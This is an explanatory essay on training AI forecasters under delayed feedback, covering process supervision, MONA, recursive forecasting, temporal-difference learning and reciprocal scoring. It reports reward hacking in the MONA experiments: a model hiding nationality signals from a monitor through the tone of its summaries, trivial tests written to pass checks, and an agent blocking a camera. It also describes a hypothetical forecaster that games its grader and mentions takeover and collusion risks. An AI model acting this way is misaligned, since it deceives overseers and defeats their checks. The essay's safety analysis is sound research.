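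A model that correctly guesses that a share price will rise may be right at both 30 days and one year because of the same price movement, which would make the rankings look more stable across horizons than the models' skill is. Taking the 30-day scores from one set of questions and the one-year scores from another would be safer. The models should also have forecast under the same conditions, since web search may give a system an advantage at 30 days that shrinks at a year, when there is less relevant news to find.

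A test of whether short-horizon rankings hold at one year would mostly cover models that their developers had already replaced. A system that made its first forecasts in May 2026 will not have one-year scores until May 2027. If the rankings held across many older models with different designs, a developer would have some reason to expect them to hold when its next model is included. Three-year forecasts would need a separate test once their outcomes arrive.

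## Judging the reasoning before the outcome is known

A developer who scores one-month forecasts has to wait a month for the outcomes. A judge, either a person or another model, can check whether the reasoning behind a forecast is sound within minutes, whether the question is about next week or 2050. Process supervision rewards the quality of a model's reasoning steps instead of its final result. It doesn't require an outcome, so the accuracy of the rewards depends entirely on how good the judge is.

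### Ought's case for supervising the process

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for process supervision in a 2022 post for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. In what they call an outcome-based system, the developer adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result. In a process-based system, people divide the task into steps they understand and supervise each step directly. People already trust some results because of the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

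Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that, by default, AI improves fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as keeping people watching videos. They say that gathering outcome data is "somewhere between expensive and impossible" for multi-decade forecasting, policy and AI alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). They propose breaking each long task into short ones that people can demonstrate and judge.

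One example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for studies, and checks whether each is a randomised trial or an analysis of several such trials, whether its participants were similar to that person, and whether its risk of bias is low. The reviewer then summarises the studies that pass, or relaxes the question if none pass.

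The same approach works for a long-term policy question. Suppose a government wants to know how many defaults it would prevent over ten years by capping mortgage payments at 35% of a borrower's income. The figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Answer | What a judge can check now |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Defaults within ten years on the 100,000 loans made next year | Whether this is what the government needs to know |
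| Count the affected loans | 20,000 | Lenders' current records |
| Find evidence on similar caps | Two countries with ten years of data | Whether the search missed other countries |
| Estimate the effect on each loan | Risk of default falls from 8% to 5% | Whether the borrowers compared were otherwise alike |
| Combine the results | 20,000 × 0.03 = 600 fewer defaults | The arithmetic |

A judge could check all of this in a few days. But the estimate in the fourth row relies on outcomes that took ten years to arrive in the other two countries. The breakdown lets the government use the late outcomes of earlier policies instead of its own. If no country had tried a cap, the judge could only check whether the reasoning was plausible.

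Even if every step is correct, the forecast can still be wrong because a step is missing. Lenders might respond to the cap by offering 40-year loans, which have lower monthly payments. If 8,000 of the affected borrowers took these loans and defaulted as often as before, the cap would prevent only 12,000 × 0.03 = 360 defaults. Stuhlmüller and Byun treat the breakdown into steps as a task that the system could also perform, but someone still has to recognise a good breakdown. Small errors in judging the steps also add up. If a forecast needs ten steps and the judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each, the chance of being right about all ten is only about 60%.

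### Why a missing reward can be safer

Stuhlmüller and Byun also argue that a capable system may learn to influence the measurement instead of doing the task. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent manage its mortgages and rewards it for each loan that borrowers pay off within ten years. Shortly before the ten years are up, the agent could give struggling borrowers new loans to pay off the old ones. The old loans would be recorded as successes, although the borrowers still owed the money. Without the ten-year reward, training cannot reinforce this plan.

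They concede that training on outcomes is hard to resist, because it nearly always improves whatever measure the developer tracks. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained on final results replaced more structured ones. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post doubted that companies would keep a system process-based under the pressure to train on outcomes. That pressure is weaker for a ten-year outcome, which arrives too late to train on, but a company could still train on a surrogate such as first-year payments.

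### Experiments with short-sighted training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested whether judging single steps removes the incentive to manipulate later rewards. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Its target is multi-step reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through a combination of steps that the designer would not want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action with the highest value of

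reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

MONA replaces the second term with a judge's opinion:

reward for this step + judge's estimate of the step's later value

With ordinary training, a step that makes a later reward easier to get becomes more probable even if nobody understands why it helps. With MONA, it becomes more probable only if it earns a reward immediately or the judge expects it to be useful.

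One experiment used invented loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first summarised each application without giving the applicant's nationality. A monitor, a fixed copy of the same model, deducted reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only its own summary, and received 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that an applicant's income and expenses indicated the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality indicated it every time. Without using nationality, the best possible average was therefore

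0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the invented data, the correct decision was to accept every Welsh applicant and reject every English one, and the model had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote that her debt-to-income ratio was very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income.

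With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance. Both models received the same rewards, but ordinary training also used the reward for the decision to reinforce the summary that came before it.

In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The judge checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

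In the third task, an agent in a small simulated grid could earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box before pushing boxes into a hole. MONA prevented this too, and *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the result with the published code. When Farquhar and colleagues added large random errors to the judge's estimates, the agent had to optimise over more steps to perform well, but the extra steps also made it more likely to block the camera.

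The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judge's opinion of a summary with the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it used the summary to make a decision. The model in training again learned to signal nationality through tone. A bank could bring back the incentive that MONA removes if it used ten-year repayment records to grade each step of its agent's work.

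### What the judge's foresight costs

Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA model will, almost by definition, earn less reward than one trained in the ordinary way. In the loan task, the maximum reward was 0.4 instead of 1, but the designers did not want the model to earn the other 0.6. In other tasks, the model would miss good strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that a judge would probably have rejected, because it looked like a blunder to leading players, who recognised only later that it was brilliant.

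Farquhar and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. If the judge rates each action by how well an expert would do after it, and training works perfectly, the model does at least as well as the expert because it can choose the highest-rated action at each step. With perfect ratings, it would find the best strategy. The loss in performance therefore depends on how much the judge fails to foresee.

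*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that judging individual steps will take a great deal of work when future systems do most of their own planning. A sensible step in the tenth month of a project may depend on everything learned in the first nine. A judge who looks only at that step can't tell whether it is right, and might have to repeat much of the project to find out. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for today's systems, whose failures they think developers can still detect and correct.

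The experiments support the claim that training without a long-term reward removes a danger, but they don't show that a judge can replace the outcome as a guide to accuracy. The longest task had 50 moves, and every reward was available immediately. In the loan task, MONA still rewarded the final decision for being correct, but a real bank would learn whether it was correct only years later.

MONA also cannot prevent reward hacking within a single step, and forecasts are often made in one step. If confident prose raises the judge's grade, training reinforces it immediately. According to the Alignment Forum critique, a model's explanations are likely to become gradually more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false on points the judge cannot check.

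### A forecaster that only looks accurate

In April 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Recursive forecasting*, in which Arun imagines a case of this failure. In August 2032, a model called Requiem makes excellent one- and two-week forecasts, and its one-month forecasts are noticeably better than those of the best human forecasters. When a user asks about the presidential election in November, its answer is more polished and persuasive than its usual short-range forecasts. But over the following weeks, events do not develop as it predicted.

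In the story, the developer always rewarded Requiem soon after it answered, so it could use the actual outcome only for forecasts that resolved within about a month. For longer forecasts, a second model immediately graded how good the answer looked. Requiem therefore learned to answer short-range questions accurately and to make its long-range answers look good to the second model.

Requiem's long-range forecasts could be bad because it is unable to predict that far ahead, or because it has the ability but does not use it, since training never rewarded accuracy on such questions. The developer may be able to correct the second problem by changing the reward, and Arun proposes to reward each forecast by how well it predicts the model's next forecast. Correcting the first requires a better model or more information, and some events may be impossible to predict at all.

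Low accuracy on distant questions can't show which explanation is right, because even a forecaster using its full ability is usually less accurate at longer horizons. Arun's main clue is that Requiem also gets intermediate events wrong, although its short-range record suggests it should have predicted them.

A developer could turn this clue into a test. Suppose in August the model's election forecast assumes a 70% chance that the central bank will raise interest rates in September. In a separate conversation on the same day, with the same documents, the developer asks directly about the September decision and gets an answer of 30%. One disagreement could be chance. But if, over several hundred such pairs, the direct answers had an average Brier score of 0.12 and the probabilities inside the long forecasts scored 0.20, the model would be able to predict these events better than it did in its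 long forecasts. If both scored 0.20, it would be more likely that the model couldn't do better. This test takes only a month because it scores the intermediate events, not the election.

The test could still miss one kind of inability, because a model might predict the interest rate and the next opinion poll well but be unable to work out what they mean for the election. To check this, the developer could train the model on a few hundred long-range questions with known outcomes and test it on unrelated subjects. A few hundred examples can't teach a model much about the world, so a large and immediate improvement would suggest that it already had the ability. The model's knowledge cutoff would have to be earlier than the outcomes of these questions.

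Arun reports no experiment in which a real model behaved like Requiem. The story describes a way training could fail, but is not evidence of how often that happens.

### What a model trained on short tasks would aim at in long ones

A developer could avoid Requiem's problem by training only on short tasks with real outcomes and never asking a judge to grade long ones. But it is unclear what the model would aim at when given a long task. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano debated this in the comments on Ngo's post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*. The post criticised an essay in which Christiano had warned that AI systems might pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want.

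Ngo and Christiano both thought a model's abilities could carry over to longer tasks. Ngo expected developers to teach systems good reasoning on tasks with quick feedback and then use those systems on longer ones. Christiano suggested several ways this could work. For example, a model that has learned to group hours into days and days into weeks when it plans might then group weeks into months. They disagreed about whether the model's goals would carry over in the way people want.

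Ngo's strongest reason for optimism was that long tasks differ too much from short ones for a narrow goal to carry over. Reducing reported crime over 100 minutes has very little to do with reducing it over a year, so training on the short task hardly determines what the model would do in the long one. The habit of following instructions is much more general, and developers can train it on a wide range of tasks. If that habit carries over instead, Ngo saw no reason to expect a strong bias towards goals that are easy to measure.

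Christiano's strongest reply was that a model might learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly, rather than learning to follow the instructions. On short tasks the two look the same, and seeking high ratings may earn more reward because training rewards high ratings. On a long task they could lead to different actions, and the short tasks would not have taught the model which to prefer. Christiano considered it an open empirical question how well training on short tasks carries over to long ones.

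Ngo's position is stronger for forecasting than for most tasks. He thought prediction might be an exception to his point about narrow goals because it is such a natural concept, though he said this probably depends on the type of prediction. If a developer scores every short forecast against reality, the model can do well only by being accurate, and it may then try to be accurate at longer horizons too. Adding a judge's grades for long forecasts would teach it a different rule for those, so a developer might do better not to train on long forecasts at all.

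One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same short-range outcomes and giving one of them extra training on long-range questions graded by a judge. Both would then forecast events a year ahead. If the copy with the extra training wrote more persuasive answers but scored worse, that would be evidence for Arun's story. If it scored better, the extra training would have taught it something useful about long-range reasoning.

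### Where judges learn which reasoning is good

Judging a ten-year forecast before its outcome is known requires a standard for good reasoning. In mathematics, the rules of proof provide that standard, and final answers are easy to check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained only to judge whether final answers were correct also got better at judging individual steps. The improvement carried over more directly in mathematics than in AI agent tasks, which are closer to forecasting and policy work.

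Experts can also write a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the forecaster considered base rates. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that a rubric can give credit for a well-supported forecast that turns out to be wrong, while scoring by outcome can give credit for a lucky guess. But according to the paper, earlier work on rubrics left open how to design criteria for forecasting. Experts may value base rates because forecasters who used them scored better, so the rubric would still depend on outcomes, mostly from short horizons. The judge then faces the same uncertainty as the model about whether a lesson from one-month questions holds at ten years.

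Outcomes can also correct overconfidence that a judge may miss. Turtel and colleagues attribute part of their model's better calibration to the large penalty for forecasts that are confident and wrong. A judge grading forecasts before the event can't tell which confident forecasts will be wrong, and may prefer forecasts that are confident.

An AI system's written reasoning may leave out whatever determined its answer. *GroundEval* (2026) therefore proposes grading records of what the system did, such as which evidence it could see and when, instead of its explanation. This would catch a forecaster that cited a report it had never opened, but it can't show whether the forecaster drew the right conclusion from a report it had read.

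A bank could test its judge on old loans. It might take 1,000 mortgages from 2016, have two models estimate each loan's risk of default within ten years, and ask the judge to choose the better-reasoned estimate without seeing whether the borrower defaulted. Choosing at random would pick the more accurate estimate half the time. If the judge picked it 62% of the time, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, its grades would contain information about ten-year accuracy.

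When models change every few months, the bank can keep the same judge and replace only the models that make the estimates, so a result from 2026 remains useful for judging a model released in 2027. But the bank would have to repeat the test for each new model, because a model trained to score well with the judge may produce reasoning that the judge overrates. The bank could run this test immediately by giving the new model the same old applications.

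The test is much harder for public events. A judge who remembers the pandemic can't fairly grade a 2016 forecast about 2020, because they tend to prefer reasoning that leads to what they know happened. A developer can train a model on text from before 2016 and use it as the judge, but almost every qualified human expert remembers the last ten years.

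## Rewarding each forecast by the next one

A forecaster's own later forecasts are another early signal. Nobody can score an election forecast three months before the vote, but a month later the forecaster will have seen new polls and should know more. Arun proposes recursive forecasting to prevent persuasive but careless long-range forecasts like Requiem's. The developer rewards each forecast by how well it predicts the next one, and compares only the last with what happened.

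### An election forecast in three links

Arun's example starts on 7 August, three months before an election, with one forecast a month.

| Date | What the developer asks | What the developer can now score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September? | Nothing yet |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October? | The August forecast, against September's |
| 7 October | Who will win? | The September forecast, against October's |
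| 7 November | Nothing | The October forecast, against the result |

Suppose the model gives a candidate a probability of 0.60 in August, 0.68 in September and 0.75 in October. The candidate wins, so the outcome is 1.

| Link | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| August to September | 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08 | 0.0064 |
| September to October | 0.75 − 0.68 = 0.07 | 0.0049 |
| October to the result | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.0625 |

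The three errors add up to 0.40, the gap between the August forecast and the outcome. Their squares add up to 0.0738, while the ordinary Brier score of the August forecast is 0.16. For a good forecaster, these two numbers are equal on average, because later changes in the forecast are uncorrelated with earlier ones.

The method works because a good forecaster's expected next forecast equals its current one. Suppose the August forecaster thinks there is a 75% chance that the September polls will raise its forecast to 0.68, and a 25% chance that they will lower it to 0.36. Its August forecast should be the average, 0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.60. If the average were 0.65, it should already say 0.65 in August. Predicting the average also minimizes the expected squared error against the next forecast, so an honest forecast of the election gets the best expected reward. When the two forecasts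 come from different forecasters, *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) requires that both start from the same prior probabilities and update them rationally, and that the second sees and believes the first one's honest report.

The argument that the model should be honest at every link works backwards from the election. In October, the model does best by reporting its true probability, because the developer will compare that forecast with the result. In September, it does best by predicting the honest October forecast, and so on back to August. If the August model could foresee a mistake in the September forecast, the September model would have a reason to avoid it, assuming the later model is at least as good at noticing the mistake.

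### Temporal-difference learning

Recursive forecasting borrows from temporal-difference learning, an older method of reinforcement learning. Its basic rule is

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the present situation, including everything the forecaster knows, and *s*′ is the next one. *V*(*s*) is the present forecast and *V*(*s*′) the next one. The reward *r* is whatever arrives between the two. In the election example it is 0 until the last link, when it is 1 if the candidate wins. The discount factor *γ* determines how much later rewards count, and here it is 1. The step size *α*, between 0 and 1, determines how far the rule moves *V*(*s*) towards *r* + *γV*(*s*′).

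With a step size of 0.5, the rule would move the August forecast halfway from 0.60 to 0.68, to 0.64. No forecast follows the October one, so *V*(*s*′) is 0 and the rule would move the October forecast halfway from 0.75 to 1. In a language model, the algorithm would change the weights so that the model gave a higher probability in similar situations.

*Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who expects to get home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam, the driver expects the trip to take another 25. The driver already knows that 30 minutes was too low and can learn from the error before getting home.

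The next forecast can even be a better training target than the outcome. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a player who reaches an unfamiliar position in a game, then a position from which players are known to lose 90% of the time, and finally wins by luck. Training on the outcome would teach the player that the unfamiliar position was good, while training on the next forecast would correctly teach that it leads to a 10% chance of winning.

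Sutton also tested this on a simple random walk. The walk started in the middle of a row of five positions and moved left or right with equal probability until it left the row. The learner had to estimate, from each position, the probability that the walk would leave on the right. Sutton used 100 training sets of ten walks each. Training only on final outcomes gave the largest errors. Training only on the next prediction gave the smallest errors when the learner saw each set repeatedly. When it saw each set once, the best method also passed some of each correction back to earlier predictions.

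But the next forecast is a bad target if it leaves out information that the earlier one used. In Sutton's counterexample, the losing position always leads to a win if the player reached it from the unfamiliar one. A bank could have the same problem if its model was given the loan contract in the first year but only the payment history in the second. The first forecast might correctly allow for a rise in payments in year three, and training would then move it towards a second forecast that did not. To prevent this, the bank would have to keep the contract and give it to every later version of the model.

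Sutton proved that a simple form of the method gives correct forecasts on average after enough training. The proof requires a small step size, forecasts that depend linearly on the observations, and a fixed process in which the next situation depends only on the present one. Language models forecasting world politics meet neither of the last two requirements, so the proof does not guarantee that recursive forecasting works for them.

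Arun is also more interested in getting a model to use the forecasting ability it already has than in teaching it to forecast. The developer would explain the rewards to the model, which might then forecast well even before any training. This could work only if the model is motivated by rewards that arrive soon after its answer, and it would not help with a model motivated mainly to please the user. Arun reports no experiments, so the proposal provides no evidence of how well the method works with language models.

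### Passing a ten-year question from model to model

If the links are shorter than a model's service life, the developer can score each forecast while the version that made it is still in use. A ten-year question with a forecast every three months has 40 links. A version in use for 495 days, like the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could complete five links, so eight consecutive versions like it could cover the ten years. If the developer released a version every 60 days and always used the newest, each of the 40 forecasts would come from a different version, and all but the last would be scored against a successor's forecast.

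A model version's weights stay fixed after release, so even a score that arrives in time does not automatically improve that version. To make use of the score, the developer would have to continue training a copy or use the scored forecasts to train a later version.

A change of model version can also be mistaken for news. Suppose an old version gives an event a probability of 0.60, and its successor gives 0.70 three months later. The old forecast's squared error against the new one is 0.01. If nothing relevant has happened, the difference comes entirely from the models. The developer can check for this by asking both versions on the same day with the same documents.

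If the successor is more accurate, the 0.70 is a better target, and the chain passes the improvement back to the earlier forecast. Arun counts such progress as one source of new information. But if the successor is only more optimistic, the chain rewards the old version for anticipating that optimism. The old version may know nothing about its successor's quirks. Its honest forecast is then still its best guess of the successor's forecast, though the reward will be less accurate. For a question about 2036, the developer cannot yet tell whether the new version is more accurate or only more optimistic, even if it scores better on one-month questions.

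### Whether the lag disappears

The developer no longer has to wait ten years for a reward, but only the last forecast in the chain is compared directly with the outcome. Sutton explains how the outcome comes to affect the earlier forecasts. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 0.50 at all three stages of the election example, and the event happens every time. The next table uses a step size of 0.5. In the first three passes, the algorithm compares each forecast with the value the next forecast had before that pass. In the final row, it starts again from 0.50 and works backwards from the outcome, using each corrected forecast as the target for the one before it.

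| Training so far | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One pass | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Two passes | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| Three passes | 0.563 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| One backward pass | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.750 |

The first forward pass uses the outcome to change only the October forecast, and the August forecast doesn't change until the third pass. Without historical data, each pass would need a new election. If these were American presidential elections, the third result would arrive eight years after the first. With historical data, the developer could repeat all the passes in minutes, or do one backward pass.

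The developer could also let each correction affect several earlier forecasts. Sutton's more general rule multiplies the correction by a number *λ*, between 0 and 1, for every step further back. With *λ* = 0.3, the final result would affect the August forecast with a weight of 0.3² = 0.09. Over 40 links, the weight on the first forecast would be 0.3³⁹, which is practically zero. With *λ* = 1, the corrections to each forecast add up to the full difference between that forecast and the outcome, so the developer has to wait for the outcome to complete them.

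But a developer does not have to follow one question from beginning to end. Imagine a bank that has made ten-year loans every January since 2017 and estimates each loan's risk of default once a year. During 2027, it can observe every link in the chain on loans of different ages:

| Loans made in | Estimate in January 2027 | Target in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | After nine years | The final outcome |
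| 2019 | After eight years | The estimate after nine years |
| 2022 | After five years | The estimate after six years |
| 2027 | When the bank makes the loan | The estimate after one year |

The rows for the other years work the same way. In January 2028, the bank could train the nine-year estimates on real outcomes, use the corrected model to produce new targets for the eight-year estimates, and continue back to the newest loans. Real outcomes would then have influenced a forecast about 2037 after only one year. Because the records are private, the bank could do this with a current model.

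This avoids a nine-year wait by assuming that loans made in 2027 will behave after nine years as the 2018 loans do now. As with the surrogate index, the assumption fails if a new version of the bank's model recommends loans unlike any of the older ones. For a public event in 2036, a developer could train the last link on one-month questions that resolve now, but those outcomes would not show whether the model could predict what might happen in the years before 2036.

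### Ground truth and self-fulfilling forecasts

Arun sets four conditions for the method. The first is trustworthy ground truth at the end, because without it the model could make arbitrary forecasts as long as they agreed with its later ones. If it repeated 0.60 in August, September and October, the first two squared errors would be zero. Only the comparison of the October forecast with the election result would reward accuracy.

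This condition is easy to meet for the temperature at Abbeville, but much harder for a question such as which method of testing AI systems for hidden faults will work best. The developer might measure effectiveness by trying each method on models with deliberately added faults. The forecaster would then have a reason to recommend the method that did best on those models, even if it missed real faults. Arun also worries about questions on whether AI systems will take control from people, since systems that took control could set the forecaster's reward. For such questions, rewarding each forecast by the next one is safest when the answer arrives well before anyone could lose control of the rewards.

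The second condition is that the forecast should not substantially change the outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules. The model predicts they will not, each company decides that slowing down alone is too risky, and the forecast comes true. Shortening the time between forecasts does not solve this, because a published forecast can influence the next month's events as well as the final result. Keeping forecasts secret would help with elections, but not with loans that a bank approves or refuses because of the forecast. The problem is worse if the AI can act between forecasts.

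### Using the forecasts as rewards

The third condition is that nobody uses the forecasts as a training target for another system. For example, a bank might train a lending model by rewarding it whenever the forecaster predicts that a loan will be repaid. The lending model could then learn to write applications that make the forecaster too optimistic, or to manipulate the records that the bank later uses to measure repayment. Arun also mentions that the forecaster might cooperate with its future versions to make rewards easier to get, but is unsure how serious this risk is.

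This condition greatly limits how much the method can help with slow feedback. A chain of forecasts might give a bank better advice about ten-year risks, but the bank could not safely use those forecasts to replace the missing ten-year reward when training a model to make loans.

Finally, the model has to believe that the developer will carry out the scheme. If it thinks it is taking a test that will never affect its training, it may go back to writing answers that merely look good. Arun suggests that developers build a record of keeping such promises, and thinks that rewarding only some of the forecasts might work almost as well. Short links make these promises easier to keep while models are changing quickly. A developer who promises a reward in three months needs to keep the training process going that long, whereas a promise about 2036 depends on whether the developer will still exist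 and have any use for the old model.

### How a small bias grows

A mistake that affects only the final forecast enters the chain once. If the model can't judge elections well in October, for example, its September forecast should already allow for that. Other errors can enter at every step. If the model prefers optimistic answers and knows that its later versions do too, each forecast will be the expected next forecast plus a little extra optimism.

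With a squared-error reward, the extra amount is the same at each link. If *m* is the expected next forecast and *b* is the strength of the preference, the model chooses the *f* that maximises

−(*f* − *m*)² + *bf*

The maximum is at *f* = *m* + *b*/2, so with *b* = 0.04 the model adds 0.02 at each link. If the true probability is 0.10, the first forecast is 0.16 in a chain of 3 links and 0.90 in a chain of 40. With the log score, the same preference multiplies the odds by a roughly constant factor at each link, and Arun notes that the bias grows exponentially.

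Training can correct this bias because the bias leaves a visible gap between each forecast and the one after it. The table below assumes that each round of training halves the gap.

| Rounds of training | Bias per link | Total over 3 links | Total over 40 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0600 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0300 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0150 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.10 |

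A bias of 0.0025 per link hardly matters over three links, but over 40 it would turn a true probability of 0.10 into a forecast of 0.20. Such biases are easier to detect from link errors than from outcomes. If forecasts typically change by 0.08 from one month to the next, 256 independent questions are enough to measure the average gap with a standard error of 0.005. Measuring a bias that precisely from yes-or-no outcomes, which have a standard deviation of up to 0.5, could take 10,000 questions.

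A bias that successive forecasts share equally doesn't change the differences between them. If the August, September and October forecasts are all 0.10 too high, the errors cancel in the first two links and appear only when the October forecast is compared with the result. The developer could look for this bias on short questions, but would have to assume it was the same size on long ones.

### Predicting another group's forecasts

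Some outcomes can never be observed, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that the government never adopted. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and be accurate, their best strategy is to estimate the truth.

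They might also agree on a wrong answer. In one of the paper's examples, three people forecast pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one participant will always do the careful modelling, and expects careful forecasters to reach the same number.

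The reward can also make people ignore private information, because a fact that the other team hasn't found won't affect its median. The paper recommends large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people in June 2021, with ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather on 30 June. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.40). On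 a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group (*p* = 0.03).

The experiment shows that people can forecast about as well when their reward depends on other forecasts as when it depends on outcomes, at least when the outcomes are less than a month away. It gives no direct evidence about ten-year forecasts, and the participants were trying to match people who already had outstanding records on questions with known outcomes.

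A second study shows the risk that forecasters will agree with each other and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but the correlation between their rankings of the policies for 2020 was 0.83. Their median forecast of deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000.

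This error is not strong evidence against reciprocal scoring, because other projections were similar at the time and the study had no comparison group. But it shows that agreement between careful, independent teams is weak evidence that their numbers are right. The policy rankings partly matched later research. Both teams' combined forecasts ranked limits on large gatherings among the least effective measures, as did a European study. But the forecasters ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked, though those studies often examined less strict versions.

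In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios too. They argue it would be worthwhile even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

### Markets that settle on their last forecast

In reciprocal scoring, forecasters can't see the forecasts they are trying to match. The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose is closer to recursive forecasting, because forecasters arrive one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each new forecast, the market closes with a small, fixed probability. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome.

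The market pays each person for improving on the forecast just before theirs. If the previous forecast is *q*₀, the new one is *q* and the final one is *r*, the payment is

*r* ln(*q*/*q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *q*₀))

Someone who changes the forecast from 0.60 to 0.68 earns about 0.038 if the final forecast is 0.75, while someone who repeats 0.60 earns nothing.

People might still exaggerate to influence later forecasters. The market therefore pays the last few participants a fixed fee and scores everyone else against the final forecaster, who has seen several more pieces of independent information. With enough of this information, an early participant has too little influence on the final forecast to gain by lying. Nobody knows in advance who will be among the last. If the market has a 4% chance of closing after each forecast and pays the last five people a fixed fee, each participant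 has a 0.96⁵ ≈ 82% chance of being scored.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then a stable strategy, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Other strategies are also stable. Everyone could repeat the same forecast, although they would all earn nothing. Everyone could also swap the meanings of "yes" and "no", which Srinivasan and colleagues consider less plausible than honesty. The market has no ground truth that would expose either strategy.

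The evidence for the market is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues call for practical tests. A review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), is sceptical of the related idea of settling ordinary prediction markets on their own final price. One market correctly predicted 75% of the results of repeated scientific studies. Its organisers settled it on the final prices because the repeat studies took too long. But the traders had expected payment based on the real results, so their accuracy was no evidence that a self-resolving market works.

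The proof also assumes that everyone starts with the same prior probabilities and that their pieces of information are independent given the true answer. Successive language models are likely to violate the second assumption because they learn from much of the same text. If five versions in a row learned the same mistaken explanation of why banks fail, the fifth version's forecast would support the first one's, and a market that ended with that forecast would reward them all for the same mistake.
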